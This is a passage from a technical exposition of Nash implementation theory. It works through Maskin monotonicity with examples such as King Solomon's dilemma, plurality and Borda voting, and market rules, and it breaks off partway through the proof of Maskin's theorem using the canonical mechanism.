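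With two states there are only two ordered pairs to check, but the number grows fast. Seven voters who may rank three candidates in any strict order can produce 6⁷ = 279,936 different states, which makes about 78 billion ordered pairs. When every strict ranking is possible, there is a shortcut. Any change in preferences that lowers a for no voter can be broken into swaps of two neighbouring candidates in one voter's ranking, none of which lowers a. If the rule still chooses a after every such swap, it still chooses a after the whole change. Each state allows only 14 swaps, two for each voter, so there are about 3.9 million cases to check. The shortcut may not work when the list of states is short, because the intermediate states may not be on it.

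One pair of states that violates the condition is enough to show that a rule is not Maskin monotonic, and a general argument can show that a rule is, so nobody has to check millions of cases by hand.

### King Solomon's rule

King Solomon has to give a baby to its mother, but only the two women who claim the baby know which of them is the mother. Serrano uses Glazer and Ma's 1989 version of the problem. Ann is the mother in state α, and Beth is the mother in state β. The outcomes are a (Ann gets the baby), b (Beth gets the baby), c (Solomon has the baby cut in half) and d (everybody dies).

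| | Ann, state α | Beth, state α | Ann, state β | Beth, state β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | a | b |
| Second | b | c | c | a |
| Third | c | a | b | c |
| Worst | d | d | d | d |

Each woman most wants the baby for herself. If she can't have it, the true mother would rather see it alive with her rival than dead, while the impostor would rather see it dead. Solomon's rule gives the baby to the true mother, so it selects a in state α and b in state β.

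The rule recommends a in α but not in β. Ann ranks a first in both states, so her lower contour set at a contains every alternative in both. Beth's grows from {a, d} to {a, c, d}. Neither set loses an alternative, so Maskin monotonicity requires the rule to recommend a in β as well, and the rule fails. The same argument, with the names exchanged, shows that it also fails from β to α.

As an impostor Beth prefers c to a, and as the mother she prefers a to c. The test needs the opposite reversal, an outcome that she ranks below a in state α and above a in state β. Suppose a mechanism had an equilibrium that gave Ann the baby in state α. Beth, as the impostor, must have no way of getting anything she prefers to a, so her attainable set can contain only a and d. In state β Ann is lying and Beth is the mother, but if the two women send the same messages, Beth still has to choose between a and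 d, and she lets Ann keep the baby because she prefers a.

Solomon's own procedure does worse than that. He asks each woman who the mother is, gives the baby to the woman they both name, and has it cut in half if they disagree:

| | Beth names Ann | Beth names Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Ann names Ann | a | c |
| Ann names Beth | c | b |

In state α, honesty is not an equilibrium, because if both women name Ann, Beth gains by naming herself and having the baby cut in half. If each woman names herself, Ann gains by naming Beth. If each names the other, either gains by naming herself. The only equilibrium is for both to name Beth. In state β the roles are reversed, so in both states the baby goes to the impostor. In the story Ann does give way, and Solomon then hands her the baby, which his announced rules did not allow. Serrano calls this cheating and notes that if Beth had known what Solomon would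 do, she would probably have started to cry too. No mechanism can implement Solomon's rule exactly, though he could come close if he accepted a small chance of some other outcome.

### Only rankings count

Every monotonic rule is ordinal, meaning that its recommendations change only when some agent's ranking changes. If every agent has the same ranking in θ and θ′, the lower contour sets are also the same. Monotonicity then requires every outcome recommended in θ to be recommended in θ′, and vice versa, so the rule recommends the same outcomes in both states.

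Maskin monotonicity excludes the utilitarian rule, which picks the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. Suppose two towns must agree where to build a bridge. The upper town values only an upstream bridge, and the lower town values only a downstream one. In state 1, the upstream site is worth 3 to the upper town and the downstream site is worth 1 to the lower town. In state 2, these values are 1 and 3. The utilitarian rule picks upstream in state 1 and downstream in state 2, but each town ranks the sites the same way in both states. Any mechanism that chooses only a site therefore gives the towns the same game in both states.

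Letting the designer use lotteries gives only limited information about the intensity of agents' preferences. An agent's choices between lotteries can show, for example, whether his second-ranked outcome is closer to his first or to his last. But as Serrano notes, these choices stay the same under any positive affine transformation of his payoffs, which means multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant. If one town's payoffs are multiplied by ten, its choices won't change, but the other site may now have the higher utilitarian sum.

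One can try to avoid this by measuring satisfaction with rankings alone, but such a rule can still fail the test. For two people choosing a policy, Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that he ranks no higher (the size of his lower contour set). Their compromise is the policy whose lower score is as high as possible. Their two people are the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, Caesar wants the number as low as possible and Bibulus wants it as high as possible. The compromise is 0.5, where each scores 0.5. Now suppose Bibulus becomes more moderate and wants a policy as close as possible to 0.6. He still likes 0.5 at least as well as everything below it, and now also at least as well as everything from 0.7 up. His score for 0.5 rises to 0.8, and Caesar's does not change.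 Neither man has moved 0.5 below any policy he used to rank no higher, but the compromise moves to 0.4, where both score 0.6. The rule moves the policy away from what Bibulus wants because he has become easier to please. Echenique and Núñez get round the failure by having the two sides move in turn and using a more demanding notion of equilibrium.

### Plurality voting

Under plurality rule, the candidate whom most voters rank first wins. Suppose there are seven voters and three candidates:

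| Voters | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, b, a | b, c, a |

In the first state, a wins with three first places, against two each for b and c. In the second state, the last two voters have swapped b and c, and b wins by four to three. Those two voters rank a last in both states, so their lower contour set at a is {a} both times. The other five voters' rankings are unchanged. Since a loses in the second state without falling in any voter's ranking, plurality fails Maskin monotonicity.

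By the theorem, no voting procedure has Nash equilibria that always elect exactly the plurality winners. To elect a in equilibrium in the first state but not in the second, a mechanism would have to give some voter a move against a that is attractive only in the second state. No such move exists, because the only voters whose preferences changed ranked a last in both states.

The example reflects a more general result about *scoring rules*, in which a candidate earns a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking and the highest total wins. Plurality gives one point for first place only, while the Borda rule gives points that rise in equal steps from the bottom of the ranking to the top. *Maskin-monotonic scoring rules* (Doğan and Koray, 2014) shows that, with at least three voters, at least three candidates and any strict rankings allowed, no scoring rule is monotonic unless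 there are more candidates than voters. The one exception is plurality with three candidates and four voters. In that case, a winner always has at least two of the four first places. If no voter lowers him, he keeps them, and no rival can get more than the other two, so he remains a winner.

When there are more candidates than voters, but no more than twice as many, exactly one scoring rule is Maskin monotonic, the one that gives a point for every place except last. With seven voters and eight candidates, at least one candidate is nobody's last choice, and every such candidate wins. If a winner drops in no voter's ranking, he is still nobody's last choice, so he still wins. Ordinary elections have far more voters than candidates, so the result rules out every scoring rule for them if the designer cannot exclude any ranking.

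### Why more support can be beside the point

The word "monotonicity" suggests the weaker condition that a candidate should never do worse when a voter moves that candidate up and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Sanver and Zwicker (2006), in *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, call this *simple monotonicity*. Most of the voting rules that theorists study satisfy it, including plurality.

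Some rules in common use, such as plurality with a run-off, are not Maskin monotonic. Under this rule, the two candidates with the most first places go to a second round. Suppose that of 17 voters, 6 rank a, b, c; 5 rank c, a, b; 4 rank b, c, a; and 2 rank b, a, c. Candidate c is eliminated with 5 first places, and a beats b by 11 to 6. Now suppose the last two voters move a up to first place. Then a has 8 first places, c has 5 and b has 4. Candidate b is eliminated instead and c beats a by 9 to 8, so a loses because two voters ranked it higher.

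Maskin monotonicity implies simple monotonicity, as *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) notes, so the run-off rule, which fails simple monotonicity, also fails Maskin monotonicity. Maskin monotonicity requires a winner to keep winning when a voter moves it up one place, which simple monotonicity also requires, and when a voter swaps two other candidates ranked next to each other. Plurality fails the second requirement.

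That extra demand is hard to see as a matter of fairness. Two voters put b first, and b won, which is how most people would want an election to work. Four of the seven voters preferred b to a in both states, so one could object that b should have won from the start, but that is a complaint about plurality's first result, not about the change. Sanver and Zwicker likewise distinguish conditions that are attractive in their own right, like simple monotonicity, from those like Maskin's, whose appeal rests on strategic considerations. A rule that fails the test may still be a good statement of what ought to happen, but the designer can't implement it in Nash equilibrium.

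### The weak Pareto rule

The tolerant energy authority used the *weak Pareto rule*, which excludes an outcome only if another outcome is better for everybody. This rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity on any list of states.

Suppose the rule recommends a in state θ, and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i. Take any other outcome b. Since the rule recommends a in θ, at least one agent i likes b no better than a there, so b is in his lower contour set Lᵢ(a, θ). That set lies inside Lᵢ(a, θ′), so he still likes b no better than a in θ′. Since b could be any outcome, no outcome is better than a for everybody in θ′, and the rule recommends a there.

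The strong Pareto rule, which also excludes an outcome if another is better for some people and worse for nobody, fails the test. Suppose one of two agents prefers a to b and the other prefers b to a, so the rule accepts both outcomes. Then the first agent becomes indifferent. He still finds a at least as good as b, so Maskin monotonicity requires the rule to keep a. But b is now better for the second agent and no worse for the first, so the rule drops a.

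The weak Pareto rule passes partly because it recommends so many outcomes. When the rankings are strict, it recommends every outcome that anybody ranks first. In the seven-voter election it recommends all three candidates in the first state, and it drops only c in the second, where all seven voters prefer b to c. A designer who implements the rule excludes an outcome only when everyone strictly prefers the same alternative to it.

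The weak Pareto rule becomes much more selective when the two towns can pay each other. An outcome is then a site together with a payment from one town to the other, and each town's payoff is the value it places on the site plus or minus the payment. If the bridge is at the site with the smaller total value, the town that would gain from moving it can compensate the other and leave both better off. If it is at the site with the larger total value, no change can benefit both towns, because no change raises the sum of their payoffs. The rule therefore recommends only the utilitarian site, with any payment.

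Allowing payments creates the preference reversal that was missing before. The rule recommends the outcome "upstream, no payment" in state 1 and drops it in state 2. The lower town is the test agent, and the test outcome is "downstream, and the lower town pays 2". In state 1 the test outcome is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the lower town, less than the 0 it gets from the upstream bridge. In state 2 it is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the lower town prefers it.

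The designer can make the choice of site depend on what the bridge is worth to each town, but she can fail again if she also wants to control the payment. Suppose her rule is that the town that gets its preferred site pays the other town half of what the site is worth to the payer. In state 2 the lower town pays 1.5. In a third state the downstream site is worth 4 to the lower town and everything else is the same, so the rule raises the payment to 2. But the old outcome, downstream with a payment of 1.5, has not fallen in either town's ranking. The lower town likes it even more than before relative to any upstream bridge, and the upper town's preferences are unchanged. The rule drops this outcome anyway, which violates Maskin monotonicity, so no mechanism can implement the rule.

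## How the range of possible preferences changes the answer

Maskin monotonicity is a condition on pairs of states that the designer considers possible, so adding a possible state can only make it harder to satisfy. Plurality rule failed in the seven-voter example because of one pair of elections, and that pair would not count against it if the designer knew that one of the two could never happen. When she can exclude almost no preferences, hardly any rule that picks a single outcome satisfies the condition.

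### When every strict ranking is possible

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and each agent may rank them in any strict order. A social choice function is *unanimous* if it picks any outcome that everybody ranks first. Under these assumptions, every unanimous and Maskin monotonic social choice function is dictatorial. The theorem goes back to Muller and Satterthwaite's *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness* (1977).

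Reny (2001) proves the result in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* by changing the rankings a little at a time until it is clear who the dictator is. The table follows the proof for three voters and three outcomes when voter 2 is the dictator. In a larger group, voter 1 stands for all voters before the dictator and voter 3 for all voters after.

| State | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Outcome |
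|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | a, c, b | a, c, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, c | a, b, c | a, c, b | a |
| 3 | b, a, c | b, a, c | a, c, b | b |
| 4 | b, c, a | b, a, c | c, a, b | b |
| 5 | b, c, a | a, b, c | c, a, b | a |
| 6 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
| 7 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |

The proof repeatedly uses one consequence of monotonicity. If a voter swaps two neighbouring outcomes, a and b, in his ranking, no third outcome rises or falls. So if the function picked a or b before the swap, it picks a or b after it.

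1. In state 1 everybody ranks a first, so the function picks a. Now raise b one place at a time to the top of voter 1's ranking, then voter 2's, then voter 3's. At the end everybody ranks b first and the function must pick b, so some voter's swap of a and b changes the outcome from a to b. Let that be voter 2. States 2 and 3 are the ones just before and just after his swap.
2. From state 3 to state 4, a drops in the rankings of voters 1 and 3, but b falls behind nothing, so the outcome is still b. State 5 undoes voter 2's swap, so the outcome there is a or b. If it were b, the function would have to pick b in state 2 as well, because b falls behind nothing between state 5 and state 2. It picks a in state 2, so it picks a in state 5.
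3. From state 5 to state 6, c moves up, but not past a in anyone's ranking. The outcome is still a.
4. In state 7 voter 3 has swapped a and b, so the outcome is a or b. Everybody ranks c above b. If the function picked b, it would have to go on picking b after c moved to the top of every ranking, which would violate unanimity. So it picks a.
5. In state 7 voter 2 ranks a first and everybody else ranks it last. Any other state in which voter 2 ranks a first can only be kinder to a. So the function picks a whenever voter 2 ranks it first.

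By the same argument, every other outcome has a dictator. If two outcomes had different dictators, the function would have to pick both in a state where each dictator ranked his own outcome first. So one voter is the dictator for all outcomes.

Steps 3 and 4 need at least three outcomes. With only two outcomes and an odd number of voters, majority rule is unanimous, monotonic and not dictatorial. Requiring unanimity adds little, because a monotonic function that can select every outcome is already unanimous. If it picks *a* in some state, it must still pick *a* after *a* moves to the top of every voter's ranking, however the voters then order the rest.

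### Monotonicity and honest reporting

A social choice function is *strategy-proof* if every agent has a dominant strategy of reporting their true ranking. If the possible preferences are all the strict rankings of the outcomes, a function is strategy-proof exactly when it is Maskin monotonic.

Suppose the function is strategy-proof and picks a. Suppose also that one voter's ranking then changes, with a staying above every alternative it was above before, and the outcome becomes a different alternative, c. Reporting his true ranking was best for him before the change, so he ranked a above c, and he still does. But he could now get a by reporting his old ranking, which contradicts strategy-proofness. The outcome must therefore still be a. Changing the voters' rankings one at a time in this way shows that the function is monotonic.

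For the converse, suppose the function is monotonic, but a voter who would get a by reporting his true ranking can get b, which he prefers, by reporting a false one. He could also report a third ranking, with b first and a second. Only b is above a in this ranking, and b was already above a in his true ranking, so the function must still pick a. But nothing is above b in the third ranking, so a change from the false ranking to the third cannot stop the function from picking b. Since the function picks only one alternative, this is a contradiction, and no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking.

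The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows immediately, because a strategy-proof function that can select every outcome is monotonic and unanimous. The equivalence also means that a designer who insists on one outcome per state and cannot rule out any strict ranking gains nothing by moving from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium, a move economists had made in the hope of implementing more.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, extend half of this result to other lists of preferences, which they call *rich*. On a rich list, every monotonic social choice function is strategy-proof. The proof for strict rankings relied on there always being a third ranking that treated both a and b at least as well as before. A rich list guarantees a state with such rankings whenever b has not gained on a in anyone's ranking between the first state and the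 second. The usual preferences over bundles of goods, in which people want more of everything and like variety, form a rich list, but preferences in which money enters everyone's payoff additively, as in the example of the two towns and the bridge, do not.

Strategy-proofness does not always imply monotonicity, because agents may be indifferent. Dasgupta and colleagues consider three voters and a rule that picks b if at least two of them strictly prefer it, and a otherwise. Honesty is a dominant strategy. Now suppose all three prefer b, and then two of them become indifferent. The rule switches to a, although b has not fallen below a in anyone's ranking. The rule is therefore not monotonic and cannot be implemented in Nash equilibrium. If all three voters prefer b but vote for a, they are in a bad equilibrium, because none of them can change the result alone. Klaus and Bochet, in *The relation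 between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, also compare the two properties in economies with private goods, using unilateral monotonicity, a weaker condition than Maskin's.

### When agents may be indifferent

If the list of possible preferences includes rankings with ties, even dictatorship fails, because the dictator may have two favourites. Suppose a function picks a in one state and a different outcome, a′, in another. In a third state, everybody ranks a and a′ equal first. Neither has fallen behind any other outcome in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule must recommend both, but a function can recommend only one. As Maskin and Sjostrom note, the only monotonic functions on this list are those that pick the same outcome in every state.

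Ties also cause trouble for rules that recommend several outcomes. A rule is *Pareto optimal* if it never recommends an outcome when another is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Hurwicz and David Schmeidler showed that when every ranking is possible, including those with ties, no rule is both monotonic and Pareto optimal. Maskin and Sjostrom prove it in a footnote:

1. Take a state in which no outcome is everybody's favourite, and let the rule recommend a. Some agent j prefers another outcome, b, to a.
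2. Change the state so that everyone except j becomes indifferent between a and b, by moving b level with a in their rankings and leaving the rest alone. Agent j's ranking stays the same.
3. Nobody has come to prefer anything to a that he did not prefer before, so a monotonic rule still recommends a.
4. But b is now better for j and no worse for anyone else, so a Pareto optimal rule cannot recommend a.

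The theorem extends the failure of the strong Pareto rule to every rule that picks from among the Pareto optimal outcomes. It is less damaging than it sounds, because the rule goes wrong only where one person would gain from a change that others are completely indifferent to, and a designer may accept that.

### Recommending several outcomes

The designer can avoid dictatorship by no longer requiring a single outcome in each state. *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria* (Schmeidler and Hurwicz, 1978) shows that, with more than two people who are never indifferent, a non-dictatorial mechanism can have at least one Nash equilibrium for every combination of preferences, with every equilibrium outcome Pareto optimal. If people can be indifferent, the result still holds for weak Pareto optimality. The theorem about single-valued functions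 does not apply to such a mechanism, because it may have several equilibria with different outcomes in the same state.

The weak Pareto rule, which is monotonic whatever preferences are possible, also uses this freedom to select more than one outcome. The designer then cannot control which of the selected outcomes arises. If she picks just one of them in each state, and every strict ranking of three or more outcomes is possible, she again has a unanimous function, which is monotonic only if it always selects the same person's favorite outcome.

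Allowing several winners does not make every rule implementable, even weakly. Plurality has a single winner in each of the two seven-voter elections, so a mechanism that weakly implemented it there would also fully implement it, which is impossible.

### Restricting the preferences

The designer can also narrow the range of possible preferences, if she has good reason to. Suppose an odd number of voters must choose a point on a line, such as a tax rate. Each voter has a favourite point and, on each side of it, likes points less the further away they are. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The rule picks the median of the voters' favourite points.

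This rule is monotonic. If it picks m in one state and a point to the right of m in another, then a majority of voters have favourites at m or to its left in the first state, and a majority have favourites to the right of m in the second. So at least one voter's favourite moves from m or its left to a point p on the right of m. In the first state he prefers m to p, because p is further from his favourite on the same side, and in the second he likes p best. This is the required preference reversal, and the same argument works for moves to the left.

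The middle-favourite rule is unanimous and has no dictator, so it could not be implemented in Nash equilibrium if every strict ranking could occur. The restriction on rankings is plausible for a tax rate, but not for three candidates with different virtues. The designer must also be right about the restriction, because there is no guarantee about the outcome in a state she has left out.

### A market with two consumers

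Serrano gives an example with two consumers and two divisible goods, in which both consumers want more of each good. The first consumer owns 3 units of good 1 and 9 of good 2, and the second owns 9 and 3. The first consumer's utility is xy in both states, where x and y are his amounts of goods 1 and 2. The second consumer's utility is xy in state 1 and x²y in state 2, where he cares more about good 1.

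The designer wants to implement the *market rule*, which economists call the Walrasian rule. It recommends every allocation that a competitive market could produce. An allocation qualifies if, at some prices, each consumer gets the bundle he likes best among those he can afford with the value of what he owns, and demand equals supply.

In state 1 both consumers spend half their income on each good. At equal prices each has an income of 12 and buys (6, 6). In state 2 the second consumer spends two-thirds of his income on good 1. Let the price of good 2 be 1 and the price of good 1 be p. The first consumer's income is 3p + 9 and the second's is 9p + 3, so the market for good 2 clears when

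(3p + 9)/2 + (9p + 3)/3 = 12,

which gives p = 13/9. The first consumer then gets (60/13, 20/3), or about (4.62, 6.67), and the second gets (96/13, 16/3), or about (7.38, 5.33).

Suppose the designer asks the second consumer for his preferences and assigns the matching allocation. In state 1, he gets a utility of 6 × 6 = 36 if he is honest, but 96/13 × 16/3, or about 39.4, if he pretends that the state is 2. He sells good 1, so overstating how much he values it raises its price. He then sells about 1.6 units for 2.3 units of good 2, instead of 3 units for 3. The first consumer's utility falls from 36 to about 30.8.

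So the market rule is not strategy-proof, but it is monotonic here, because the second consumer's preferences reverse in both directions:

| Second consumer's bundle | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6), recommended in state 1 | 36 | 216 |
| (7, 5) | 35 | 245 |
| (96/13, 16/3), recommended in state 2 | 39.4 | 290.8 |
| (7, 5.8) | 40.6 | 284.2 |

In state 1 the second consumer would not leave (6, 6) for (7, 5), but in state 2 he would. In state 2 he would not leave (96/13, 16/3) for (7, 5.8), but in state 1 he would. A mechanism can therefore defeat even the false claim he would like to make. If the consumers act in state 1 as if it were state 2, the mechanism can offer him (7, 5.8), which he would take, so their behaviour is not an equilibrium. He also cannot impose the false claim alone, because the first consumer knows the state too and can report it.

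The example doesn't contradict the result about rich lists, because a list of only two states is not rich. When all the usual preferences are possible, the list is rich, but the market rule is no longer a function, because some economies have several market equilibria and the rule recommends them all. Maskin and Sjostrom note that with two consumers, any strategy-proof and Pareto optimal function on this list is dictatorial. A monotonic and Pareto optimal function is also dictatorial, because by the result on rich lists it is strategy-proof.

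### When one consumer gets the whole supply of a good

The market rule is monotonic if every consumer always ends up with some of every good. At the market prices, each consumer likes his bundle at least as well as anything else he can afford. If his preferences change but no bundle he ranked at or below his own moves above it, his bundle is still the best he can afford, and the same prices still support the same allocation.

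That argument has a gap. Outcomes are divisions of the total supply, so monotonicity compares only bundles that fit within it, but a consumer deciding what to buy at given prices ignores that limit. The gap is harmless if he has some of each good and does not have the whole supply of any. If he came to prefer an affordable bundle larger than the supply, he would also prefer a small step towards it, since he likes variety, and a small enough step stays within the supply. But if he already has the whole supply of one good, even the smallest step may exceed it.

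*Implementation of the Walrasian correspondence* (Bochet, 2007) gives an example in which two consumers each own 2 units of good 1 and 2 units of good 2, so that 4 units of each good exist. The second consumer's utility is always 2x + y, where x and y are the amounts of goods 1 and 2. The first consumer's is x + y in state B. In state A it is the same up to y = 4, but each unit of good 2 beyond that adds only a third as much. Good 1 costs twice as much as good 2, so the first consumer's budget line is 2x + y = 6.

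In state A, the first consumer chooses (1, 4), which is worth 5 to him, over (0, 6), which is worth about 4.67. The second consumer takes (3, 0), and the market clears. In state B, the first consumer prefers (0, 6), which is now worth 6, so demand for good 2 exceeds the 4 units available. No other prices support the allocation, so the market rule drops it. But the first consumer's utility differs between the states only for bundles with more than 4 units of good 2, which are not feasible. Both consumers rank all feasible outcomes the same way in both states, so there is no preference reversal to justify dropping the allocation.

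Maskin, Hurwicz and Postlewaite (1995), in *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, showed that the market rule fails monotonicity at this boundary. In Bochet's example the market rule is not even ordinal, so no refinement of Nash equilibrium will help. Mechanisms that Hurwicz and Schmeidler published separately in 1979 and 1980 avoid the problem only by assigning some consumers negative quantities when messages are out of equilibrium, which is impossible to carry out.

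A slight change to the rule restores monotonicity. Under the *constrained market rule*, each consumer gets the best bundle that he can afford and that does not exceed the total supply. In state B the first consumer can then choose at most 4 units of y, and his best bundle is (1, 4), so the rule selects the same allocation in both states. This closes the gap in the general argument for monotonicity, because the condition now covers every bundle the consumer may choose. The constrained rule still yields Pareto optimal allocations, and it is the smallest monotonic rule that includes every allocation the market rule selects.

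If preferences are convex (the technical form of liking variety) and no market allocation lies on the boundary, the two rules coincide. Serrano gives two conditions that keep market allocations off the boundary. Everyone must start with some of every good, and every good must be essential, meaning that a consumer prefers any bundle with some of everything to one that lacks a good. His example meets both conditions. Consumers there have utility xy or x²y, so they get no utility from a bundle that lacks either good. The conditions are reasonable for food and water but much less so for a detailed list of commodities, because most people consume none of most things. Even then, the two rules can differ only when one consumer ends up with the entire supply of a good.

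## Checking no veto power and building a mechanism for three or more agents

With at least three agents, a designer can implement any rule that satisfies both monotonicity and no veto power. Monotonicity alone does not guarantee this. The proof of this result, Maskin's theorem, builds a mechanism that works for any rule satisfying both conditions.

### What no veto power requires

A social choice rule F satisfies *no veto power* if it recommends every outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank top. Formally, for every state θ, outcome a and agent j,

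uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) for every outcome b and every agent i ≠ j implies a ∈ F(θ).

The condition is called no veto power because agent j, however much he dislikes a, can't stop the rule from recommending it if nobody else likes anything better. The rule may also recommend other outcomes, including his favourite. The condition is stronger than unanimity, which guarantees a recommendation only for outcomes that everybody ranks first.

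Many familiar rules satisfy no veto power when there are at least three agents. Under plurality, a candidate with all but one of the first places wins because any rival has at most one. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median rule satisfies the condition because a favourite point shared by all but one voter is the median. The weak Pareto rule satisfies it because no outcome can be better for everybody than one that somebody ranks top.

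Rules that let one person's objection block an outcome fail no veto power. Under a dictatorship, all the other agents may rank b first and the rule will still pick the dictator's favourite. A less obvious example is the one monotonic scoring rule for seven voters and eight candidates, which gives a point for every place except last. One voter can block a candidate by ranking it last, even if the other six rank it first.

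Dictatorship also shows that a rule can be implemented without satisfying no veto power. If rankings are strict, the designer can implement a dictatorship by letting the dictator choose. When every strict ranking of three or more outcomes is possible, no social choice function satisfies both monotonicity and no veto power. Any function that satisfies no veto power is unanimous, and a unanimous and monotonic function in this setting is dictatorial, which violates no veto power. Maskin's theorem therefore applies there only to rules that sometimes recommend several outcomes.

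Ties make no veto power more demanding. Suppose every agent but one ranks a and b equal first, and the remaining agent prefers b to a. No veto power requires the rule to recommend a, although b is better for one person and worse for nobody. Maskin and Sjostrom conclude that when every ranking is possible, including those with ties, no Pareto optimal rule satisfies no veto power. The same situation, in which one person gains and everyone else is indifferent, made Pareto optimality incompatible with monotonicity.

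### How Borda's rule can fail

Under Borda's rule with four outcomes, each voter gives 4 points to his first choice, 3 to his second, 2 to his third and 1 to his last. Suppose there are three voters. Voter 1 ranks the outcomes a, c, d, b, while voters 2 and 3 rank them b, a, c, d.

| Outcome | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
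| c | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| d | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Two of the three voters rank b top, so no veto power requires Borda's rule to recommend b. But a scores 10 points to b's 9, and the rule recommends only a.

Voter 1 can overrule the other two because he can rank c and d between his favourite, a, and b. He gives b three points fewer than a, while each of the others gives b only one point more than a. If d is removed, a and b tie at 7 points each, and if c is removed too, b wins. In general, with m outcomes and n voters, an outcome that n − 1 voters rank first and one voter ranks last gets (n − 1)m + 1 points. A rival can get at most m + (n − 1)(m − 1), which is m − n more. With strict rankings, Borda's rule therefore satisfies no veto power if there are at least as many voters as outcomes, and violates it otherwise.

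In this example, Borda's rule couldn't be Nash implemented even if it satisfied no veto power, because it isn't monotonic when three voters may rank four outcomes in any strict order. Its failure of no veto power matters only if the designer can rule out enough states to make the rule monotonic.

### Why the condition costs nothing when people divide goods

In an *economic environment*, the outcomes include a private good, such as money, of which every agent always wants more. An agent then ranks an outcome top only if it gives him the whole supply, so no two agents rank the same outcome top. With three agents, the no veto power condition restricts a rule only when at least two of them rank the same outcome top, so every rule satisfies it. If payments can be arbitrarily large, no agent has a top outcome, and every rule again satisfies the condition.

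This reasoning fails with two agents. "All but one" is then a single person, so the rule would have to select both the allocation that gives everything to the first agent and the one that gives everything to the second.

Maskin and Sjostrom state the result for three or more agents who always want more, and the number and preferences of any other agents don't matter. Whichever agent we set aside, at least two of those who always want more remain, and they cannot agree on a best outcome.

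In economic environments with at least three agents, a rule is therefore implementable if and only if it is monotonic, as Serrano states in a corollary to Maskin's theorem. The constrained market rule is monotonic, so some mechanism implements it when there are three or more consumers. If a third town joins the two arguing over a bridge, and all three can pay one another, the designer can implement the weak Pareto rule and so get the bridge built where its total value is greatest.

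### What a lone dissenter should get

By Maskin's theorem, any social choice rule that is monotonic and satisfies no veto power can be implemented in Nash equilibrium when there are at least three agents, whether or not the setting is economic. The *canonical mechanism* implements every such rule.

This mechanism improves on a simpler design in which everyone reports the state and the designer ignores a lone dissenter. Palfrey (1995), in a survey also titled *Implementation Theory*, calls that design the agreement mechanism. Its flaw is that every unanimous lie is an equilibrium.

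To stop agents from agreeing on a false state, the designer has to let a dissenter change the outcome. But if she gives him too much freedom, he will also dissent when the others report truthfully. Suppose all the agents report state θ and name outcome a, which the rule recommends in θ. If θ is the true state, agent i will leave the consensus if he can get something he prefers to a in θ. So the most she can safely offer him is his lower contour set, Lᵢ(a, θ), which contains the outcomes he ranks no higher than a in θ. The canonical mechanism offers each agent exactly this set, which the designer can work out because the reported state includes his ranking.

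### The three rules

Each agent sends a message with three parts: an outcome, a state, and a whole number, which may be zero. Serrano gives the rules in the form that Rafael Repullo devised in *A simple proof of Maskin's theorem on Nash implementation* (1987):

1. *Consensus.* All the agents send the same message (a, θ, 0), and F recommends a in θ. The outcome is a.
2. *A single dissenter.* All the agents except j send the same message (a, θ, 0), and F recommends a in θ. Agent j sends something else and names outcome b. If b is in Lⱼ(a, θ), so that agent j likes b no better than a according to the state the others report, the outcome is b. Otherwise it is a.
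3. *Everything else.* The agent with the highest number gets the outcome he named. If several agents tie for the highest number, the one who comes first in a fixed order wins.

In the second case, the designer trusts the dissenter, agent j, only when he asks for an outcome in Lⱼ(a, θ). He would gain nothing from such an outcome if the others were telling the truth about the state, so his request suggests that they are lying. A request for an outcome that he prefers to a in θ is not evidence of this, because he would make it even if the report were true.

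The third rule, the *integer game*, ensures that the disagreements it covers can be an equilibrium only if every agent is already getting a favorite outcome. Many economists have criticized it as unnatural.

The second rule's requirement that F recommend the named outcome in the reported state is easy to overlook, and Maskin and Sjostrom's printed version omits it. Suppose the designer wants majority rule and two of three voters prefer a to b, but all three report the true state and name b. Under the printed version, a voter who prefers a and asks for it is a single dissenter. He is refused because the reported state shows that he prefers a to b, so b is an equilibrium outcome even though the majority prefers a. With the requirement, the messages fall under the third rule, and the same voter can get a by naming it along with a higher number than the others.

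### Why the mechanism works

The proof needs only the agents' attainable sets.

| Messages | Agent | What he can get |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus on a and θ | every agent i | Lᵢ(a, θ) |
| Agent j alone departs from a and θ | agent j | Lⱼ(a, θ) |
| | everyone else | any outcome |
| Everything else | everyone | any outcome |

An agent who leaves a consensus becomes the single dissenter and can get any outcome the second rule allows him, including a itself. An agent who is already the single dissenter has the same options, because he can change his request or rejoin the others. If another agent also changes his message, at least two agents depart from the consensus, so the integer game begins and that agent can win it by naming a higher number than anybody else. Once the integer game applies, any agent can win it this way.

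The second rule makes sense only with three or more agents, because a deviator, in Maskin's words, "sticks out more obviously" when two or more others are complying. With at least three agents, any two groups that each leave out only one agent have a member in common. That member sends only one message, so the two groups can't be unanimous about different things, and the designer always knows who the dissenter is. With two agents, each group has only one member, so if they disagree, either could be the dissenter.

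Let θ* be the true state. The proof has two halves.

**Every recommended outcome is an equilibrium outcome.** Suppose F recommends a in state θ*, and every agent sends (a, θ*, 0). The outcome is then a. By deviating alone, agent i can get only outcomes in Lᵢ(a, θ*), none of which he prefers to a in θ*. So these messages form a Nash equilibrium. This half of the proof uses neither monotonicity nor no veto power.

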